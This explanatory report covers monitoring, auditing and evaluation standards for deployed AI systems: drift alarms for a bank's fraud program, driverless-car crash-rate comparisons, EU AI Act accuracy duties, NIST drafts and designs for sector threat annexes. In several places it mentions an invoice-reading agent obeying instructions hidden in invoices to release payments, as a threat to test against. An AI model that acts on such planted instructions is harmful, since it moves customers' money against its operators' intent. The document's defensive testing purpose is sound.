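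High volume can also make a significance test detect changes too small to matter. With 10 million payments a day, a rise in the flagged share from 1.09% to 1.10% is about three standard errors, so the test would detect it. But the rise means only 1,000 more held payments a day, on top of about 109,000. The bank should set its alarms by the size of change that would matter to it.

An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year if it is run every week. A cumulative-sum chart reduces this problem by adding up evidence over time. Each week, the auditor adds that week's errors to a running total, subtracts a reference number, and resets the total to zero if it is negative.

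For weekly audits of 800 cases with 8 errors expected, a reference number of about 11.5 works well for detecting a doubling. Three weeks with 13, 14 and 15 errors would bring the running total of errors above that number to 1.5, 4 and 7.5, which would trigger an alarm set at 7 in the third week. A rule that looked at each week separately, with a limit of 17 errors to keep false alarms to about one in five years, would not have raised an alarm in any of the three weeks.

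### When to retest or withdraw

The bank should decide in advance what it will do about each signal, since managers who like a program will find reasons to wait.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A drift alarm or a jump in complaints | Label a fresh sample of recent cases within a week |
| The cumulative total passes its alarm level | Retest fully on recent cases |
| Any change that makes the accuracy statement lapse, such as a new payment channel | Retest fully on recent cases |
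| The interval for missed frauds includes the limit | Give the program a smaller share of payments |
| The best estimate of missed frauds is above the limit | Go back to the old program |
| One case of a failure that the bank has ruled out in advance, such as an agent obeying hidden instructions to release a large payment | Switch the agent off, then investigate |

Waiting until the whole interval was above the limit would be a mistake, because a failing program could run for months while staff gathered the evidence. The bank also needs a fallback before it can withdraw the program. If it has dismantled its old program and reassigned the staff who checked payments by hand, it may have to keep using a program it knows is failing.

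### What practitioners told NIST

Many organisations have not settled these questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, collects the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The listed workshop attendances add up to 216, but the text also gives a total of over 250. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds.

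| Kind | What it measures | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missed frauds and false alarms |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Crashes that let payments through |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Correct alarms that staff overrule |
| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Instructions hidden in invoices |
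| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Missing records of refused payments |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Customers whom every bank refuses |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the team suggests that researchers may have neglected them. One attendee said that people ignore automated surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, which is also a problem with complaints.

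Attendees asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. They wanted performance baselines, along with agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. According to the papers, correct labels after release are often late, costly or unavailable. One attendee also asked what happens to drift monitoring when interventions follow quickly. Frequent interventions can hide drift. If the bank retrains its program every month and compares each month only with the last, missed frauds could rise by 10% a month and double in just over seven months without any comparison showing more than a 10% change. Comparing each month with the original baseline as well would reveal the trend.

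Incident data is also hard to share. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, no central body collects reports, and companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. Some attendees did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others complained that incident monitoring depends on what the news covers. Logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

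Rao and colleagues drew their list of difficulties from invited experts and selected papers, so it cannot show how common each difficulty is. They relay practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods but offer few solutions.

Even with better reporting, evaluators would still need to know how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reports of self-driving incidents by miles driven and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers. But the incidents came from several places, while the miles came only from California. The incidents also included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

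### Why compliance reports do not rank driverless cars

Driverless cars have some of the most detailed public failure records of any AI system. California has long required companies to report disengagements, occasions when a car under test leaves automated mode, often because the safety driver takes over. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies throughout the US to report crashes involving automated cars.

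In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that neither disengagement reports nor crash reports are enough on their own to rank systems. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a reckless rival, and one that tests downtown will report more than one that tests on quiet suburban roads. California's older disengagement reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The crash reports don't include mileage, so a company may report more crashes simply because its cars drive more.

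Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that starts with the claim and works back to the evidence. It specifies the ability being measured, the amount of exposure, the conditions of use, how events get into the data, who controls the data, and who chose the comparison. The idea is untested, and much of it is ordinary good practice. Its main value is that it starts with the claim, because people who start with whatever data they have tend to claim more than the data can support.

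Reporting thresholds can reverse a result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and removing events such as scrapes in car parks and crashes under manual control left 736. Waymo's cars, with no human driver on board, accounted for 372 of these over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a comparison that ignored the difference in reporting thresholds would make Waymo look more than 80% worse.

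Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact involving their driverless cars. Human drivers report far less. About half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read all 372 crash accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64, which gives 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

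That judgement is subjective, but only a large error would change the conclusion. If the researchers had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the other 308 crashes, or 45%. Across all companies, the records mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed.

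The results for individual cities are weaker. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

### Matching the fleet's roads and hours

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads at similar hours. They combined police crash records and mileage for 2023 from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with detailed traffic counts. This gave them a human crash rate for each combination of place, time and type of day, which they weighted by the fleet's own mileage:

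matched human rate = sum of (fleet's share of miles in a combination × human crash rate in it)

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 8 at night, and do 95% of their driving by day. Their average is 2.3. If they drove 20% of their miles at night, as a particular fleet does, their average would be 3.2. If the fleet has 1.6 crashes per million miles, its rate is 30% below the actual human average but 50% below the average matched for time of day.

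Matching helps Waymo for the same reason. The share of its fleet's driving done overnight is about four times the share for people, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a repost of the company's own account. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers with the fleet's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the human average. The fleet's crash rates were far below that benchmark.

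| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with matched human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Awan reports that the 82% reduction amounts to 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That implies about 80 injury crashes where human drivers would have had nearly 440. Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare.

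CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that new robotaxis should be compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, not with the whole ageing fleet. An earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles made both comparisons. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

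Streetsblog (2026) calls human driving far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car safe. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results also provide little evidence about other companies' cars.

Empty cars have a larger effect on the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 66% of human-driven crashes but only 28% of driverless ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers,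 so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That estimate is based on 80 crashes with passengers, and it concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen.

Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes, so the method doesn't require mileage. Driverless cars had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one car turns across another's path. The method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show which company's cars crash least.

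It also shows how easily the records can mislead a monitor. Waymo lists no operator for its driverless cars, while its former rival Cruise listed a remote one, so a filter for "none" returns almost only Waymo crashes. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts, which the companies supply. The recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. An organisation that uses a language model to label its own incident reports could introduce the same bias.

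### Who can see the data an auditor needs

Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's mileage figures, though the company would need to have overstated them more than threefold to erase the difference the study found. Lin and colleagues observe that whoever has the best data is usually the least independent. They recommend open methods, outside replication and controlled access to company data. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to keep one record per crash.

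*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit as continuous statistical monitoring. The auditor writes each requirement as a measurable constraint, such as no more than 2,000 missed frauds a day, and keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking it. When that risk exceeds a set level, someone intervenes. The paper points to statistical methods that remain valid however often the auditor looks at the data, which would avoid the build-up of false alarms from repeated weekly tests.

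The definition of fairness has to be chosen before errors are measured, as a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, showed. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently.

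The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. One of its methods requires audit cases that are statistically interchangeable with the cases used to set it up, and drift can make them differ. Auditors also need access, and how much they get varies widely.

| Auditor | Usual access | What they could examine at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Full | Every payment, score and later fraud report |
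| Trusted outside auditors | Partial, under agreed controls | Test methods and a sample of decisions |
| Regulators | Partial or full | Records and logs they have the power to demand |
| Researchers and campaign groups | Inputs and outputs only | Payments they make themselves |
| Customers | Their own cases | Payments the bank held or failed to stop |

An outside researcher could discover that the bank holds too many honest payments but could hardly estimate how many frauds it misses. Estimating missed fraud requires a random sample of unflagged payments, with their scores, the program version and any later fraud reports. Lin and colleagues warn that organisations often cannot recover such information afterwards. The bank therefore has to start recording it before release, whether or not a law requires it, or auditors will not be able to measure how much fraud the program missed.

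## Writing sector threats into evaluation standards

An organisation that records its errors carefully can still choose which to report, unless a law or standard specifies which errors it must report. Current and draft rules mostly call for an accuracy figure or a sound method of producing one. Few list the attacks that a system in a particular sector must withstand.

### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

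Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that score people's credit or sort job applications. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains four main duties:

- The system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
- Its instructions for use must declare its levels of accuracy and the metrics used.
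- It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.
- It must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

The last two duties need different tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted changes in a model's output. For example, a scan from a hospital's new machine tests the third duty, and one that an intruder has altered tests the fourth.

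Article 15 also requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause a mistake (adversarial examples), and attacks on confidentiality. These categories are broad enough to last for some time. For example, instructions hidden in an invoice are not on the list, but they would probably count as inputs designed to cause a mistake.

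The declared accuracy is the weak point, because Article 15 neither defines an "appropriate" level nor names a metric. The maker of a lending program that predicted everyone would repay could declare a high accuracy, and so could the maker of a payment screen that flagged nothing. A regulator could object that plain accuracy is the wrong metric here, but Article 15 offers no alternative and instead tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 helps a little, since it requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the declared accuracy.

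Article 15 would not apply to the bank's payment screen, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The bank would have to declare the accuracy of its credit-scoring program but not of its payment screen.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The copy of *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

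### European and international standards

European standards are meant to specify what "appropriate" means in practice. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it and in October 2025 adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Without a cited standard, each company has to defend its choice of metric and the level of accuracy it considers appropriate.

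CEN and CENELEC planned one standard for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity. The split suits the specialists who write them, but both should require results from the same version of a product at the same settings. Otherwise a company could pass each with a different configuration.

The international standard ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, already describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort cases into classes, so two laboratories with the same outputs and labels should calculate the same sensitivity. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, applies general software testing principles to AI, but neither lists the attacks that systems in a particular sector face.

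### NIST's drafts

Many NIST pages now use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The change follows the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new term does not imply a more capable system, since NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page dates the agency's work on SI to its tests of fingerprint matching in the late 1960s.

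NIST's most general draft, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), outlines an international standard for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's term for all the ways of checking an AI system. It treats evaluation as the umbrella term and testing as one method of evaluation, which follows a strictly specified procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against the needs of a particular user. A vendor could verify that its fraud program catches 95% of the frauds in an agreed dataset, but validating the program for a bank requires knowledge of that bank's payments.

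The outline is deliberately sector-neutral. It does not prescribe methods, because NIST considers the field too fast-moving. NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, and does not expect to maintain it afterwards. Someone else would therefore have to maintain any threat list it included.

Progress has been slow. When NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, the TEVV document was still an outline, while a companion on documenting models and datasets had reached a full public draft. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, says the team is working to turn the outlines into concrete text.

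NIST's AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is narrower and covers automated benchmarks, in which software runs the questions and scores the answers. It divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them where time, expertise or money is short. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Other institutes were still citing that first draft in July.

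The third document, AI 200-2, is the most relevant to a bank or hospital because it concerns real-world impact. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build an assessment to suit one organisation. The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, tests a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

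Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The bank might apply them to its invoice-reading agent like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The bank states what it needs to find out, which is whether the agent can safely release payments without a person's approval.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses two events, an attack exercise with forged invoices and a month of supervised use. Its tools are the payment ledger and a questionnaire for staff. Its blocks are fraudulent payments released, honest payments delayed and staff corrections.
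3. **Apply and measure.** It runs both events on the same version of the agent and collects the data for each block.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results imply for the decision, including what they leave open. If the agent resisted forged invoices but nobody tried forged emails, the bank could let it read invoices only.

The outcome depends heavily on the second stage, because a bank that did not know about hidden instructions could follow all four stages and still leave that threat out. NIST took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October 2026.

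NIST is also updating its catalogue of attacks, which could supply some of the missing knowledge. A draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November concentrates on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Its new index lets other documents refer to individual attacks, so a sector standard could cite an entry instead of writing its own description. On 24 November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a system improves someone's ability to carry out a task.

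### The AI institutes' best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in July. The document builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects agreement between institutes to make evaluations more comparable.

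Some of the advice in NAAIMES is more specific than NIST's outline. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and NAAIMES warns against doing this on the questions that produce the final score. It suggests keeping two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported result. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the reported result would rest on 40 to 60. If the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 for all 200. NAAIMES therefore adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

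The document also warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever is easy to score automatically. It recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and using worst-case statistics instead of averages to assess risk.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) leaves out much of what a sector standard would need. It does not cover red-team tests, tests of agents or studies of how people perform with a system. It also excludes building new evaluations and interpreting results, so an evaluator could follow it perfectly and still not know whether a score of 80% was good enough for a hospital.

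The network's members plan to work on agents next. In an earlier account of their discussions, AISI reported that they had reached a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how to do it.

### Three designs for a sector standard

Standards bodies could account for a sector's threats in three ways. The first is a general standard with an annex for each sector. The main text would define the terms, statistics and report format, and each annex would list the attacks and hazards to test. The second is a separate standard for each sector, as face recognition has for attacks using masks and photographs. The third is a method such as TEVV-Athlon, which leaves each organisation to write its own tests.

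| | General standard with sector annexes | Separate sector standards | Method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the threat list | A sector committee, under common rules | Each sector's standards committee | Each organisation |
| How often it changes | Every few months, if the list is outside the main text | At each revision, often years apart | Whenever the organisation chooses, or never |
| Who tests | Vendors for their products, users or laboratories for the rest | Mostly specialist laboratories, where they exist | The organisation or its consultants |
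| Cost to a small firm | Moderate, because firms can share some tests | High, unless the vendor already holds a certificate | Low for a token effort, high for a good one |
| Comparable results | Within a sector, and partly between sectors | Within a sector | Rarely |

The main difficulty with separate standards is that they are revised slowly. ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers masks and photographs, first appeared in 2017, and the next edition followed in 2023. Six years is tolerable for silicone masks but far too long for video generators. A mathematical result that NIST (2026) announced in June also counts against fixed lists. It extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

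An annex can avoid this problem if the standard fixes the form of each entry and a separate register holds the entries. A committee could then add an attack within weeks, without reopening the whole standard. But someone has to fund the register and decide how to handle disagreements among members over whether an attack is real. A committee dominated by vendors might be slow to list attacks that their products fail to stop.

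Small firms benefit most from shared tests. Suppose a payments annex has 20 entries and each test costs €5,000. A firm that ran every test itself would pay €100,000. If 12 of the tests concern only the vendor's product and 50 firms use it, the vendor can run those 12 once for €60,000 and charge each firm €1,200. Each firm would still pay €40,000 to run the other eight on its own system, for a total of €41,200. Public programmes could take over a few of the shared tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that one such programme, NIST's AITE, already runs models on private data, although participation is voluntary.

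A method-only standard looks cheaper because a firm can decide to do very little. According to AISI, the French institute in the international network recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then running light tests to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. This advice is useful, but a small firm may not know which attacks to look for and will probably copy its vendor's tests.

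Results are hardest to compare under the third design. Two banks could test the same invoice agent, one allowing attackers a single attempt and the other ten, and report attack success rates that differ fourfold. A supervisor reading both reports might wrongly conclude that one bank had the safer agent.

The annex design therefore looks strongest for threats that many firms share. A separate standard is worth writing when the task is narrow and laboratories can reproduce the attack, as they can with masks. The method-only design suits unusual systems, for which a committee would have no shared threats to list.

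### A sample annex entry

An annex entry has to be specific enough that two testers would run nearly the same test, but it can leave the acceptable failure rate to the institution or its regulator. Here is an invented entry for banks that identify customers by voice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal uses a cloned voice to pass a telephone identity check |
| Applies to | Any institution that uses voice recognition to identify customers |
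| Reason for listing | Confirmed incidents at two institutions, or one successful laboratory demonstration |
| Attacker | An outsider with 30 seconds of the customer's recorded speech, a listed cloning program and three calls |
| Cases | At least 100 consenting volunteers for each cloning program |
| Success | The check accepts the cloned voice within three calls |
| Results to report | Success rate for each program, with a 95% interval; share of genuine callers rejected at the same setting |
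| Tester | Someone independent of the team that built or sells the check |
| Pass mark | The institution sets it before the test and records its reasons |
| Review | Cloning programs every three months; everything else every year |
| Removal | Only when no institution in the sector uses voice checks |

The number of cases is a compromise between precision and cost. If no clones succeed against 100 volunteers, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The test would easily detect a check that accepts half of all clones, but it could not reliably distinguish a product that accepts 5% of clones from one that accepts 10%. To rank products, a committee would have to require several hundred volunteers, which small vendors might not be able to afford.

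The review field keeps the fast-changing part of the entry separate from the rest. Results from different quarters will not be strictly comparable because later clones will be better. Testers could run one old cloning program alongside the new ones to show whether a change in the success rate came from the check or the attackers.

### Flexibility, reliability and checklists

Technology companies tend to favour a general framework. TechNet's members include many leading US AI developers, and its *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025) welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching TEVV framework and pointed out that members already use established methods. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". There is a good case for a general framework, because a hospital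 would waste money on a test designed for a meal-planning chatbot, and rules written for this year's agents may not suit next year's.

The Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents want some requirements to apply in every sector. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asks NIST to make repeated runs "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". It also asks for worst-case results and the severity of failures alongside the average. In transcripts of conversations with simulated airline customers, the team found that every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy score did not reveal.

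NAAIMES also recommends several runs per question, but it lets evaluators weigh the number against their budget. The Princeton position is stronger for agents that act without supervision, but a standard could require repeated runs only where outputs vary.

Civil rights groups would go further than either. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask for benchmarks specific to housing, lending, employment, healthcare and other sectors, with stricter requirements where the stakes are high. The alliance tried out AI 800-2 by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. It found that the first step, deciding what to measure, mattered most. Manual checks also caught invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

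The letter shows a weakness in any annex that lists only threats, because a model can discriminate without anyone attacking it. An annex for lending should therefore also list hazards. One entry could require testers to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and to report how often the two decisions differ.

Jake Taylor also calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), arguing that systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone can check them. Taylor set up NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI.

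Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, expects pressure to turn even the flexible TEVV-Athlon into a checklist. In his experience, organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He cites the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. An annex would have the same problem, because developers would train their systems to resist the listed attacks, and the results might improve much more than security.

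This effect can be large. Detectors of morphed photographs, for example, can do far worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software. A standard could measure a similar gap by requiring testers to also try attacks that are not on its list. Suppose testers try 200 listed attacks and 2 succeed, then try 50 of their own and 10 succeed. The success rates are 1% and 20%, and even the lower end of the confidence interval for the unlisted attacks is about 10%. The difference shows that the developer has prepared for the list. Buyers need both rates, because the unlisted attacks must stay secret and change with every test, which makes their success rate harder to compare between products.

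A checklist still helps an organisation that would otherwise test no attacks. It is riskier for a large bank, whose managers might stop looking for new threats once the program has passed. A requirement to add a few attacks from the organisation's own incidents would mean little extra work for such a bank.

### Sectors without a complete standard

There is still no complete standard for testing AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps, furnaces and power grids. The AI Act classes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, so their makers will have to declare accuracy levels from December 2027.

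Engineers in this sector already work to demanding targets for ordinary equipment. IEC 61508, one of the standards the Princeton researchers recommend as a model, grades safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years. The second level would take ten times as long. Engineers can rely partly on analysing the design of conventional equipment, but NIST notes that formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

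Control systems are also hard to test on past records, because their decisions change what happens next. Suppose a program adjusts the chlorine in a town's water. An intruder makes a sensor read 20% too high, so the program adds too little. Testers can't tell from old readings how the water would have changed, so they need a simulator of the plant. They should count an attack as successful when the simulated chlorine stays below the safe level for longer than a stated time, since a single wrong dose may do no harm.

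An annex for water companies could take its attack types from NIST's catalogue and its failure targets from IEC 61508. The committee would still have to agree on how closely a simulator must match the plant. Until it did, the safest design would be a conventional controller that keeps the dose within fixed limits whatever the AI system recommends. Testers would then only have to show that an attacker who controlled the AI system could not push the dose outside those limits.
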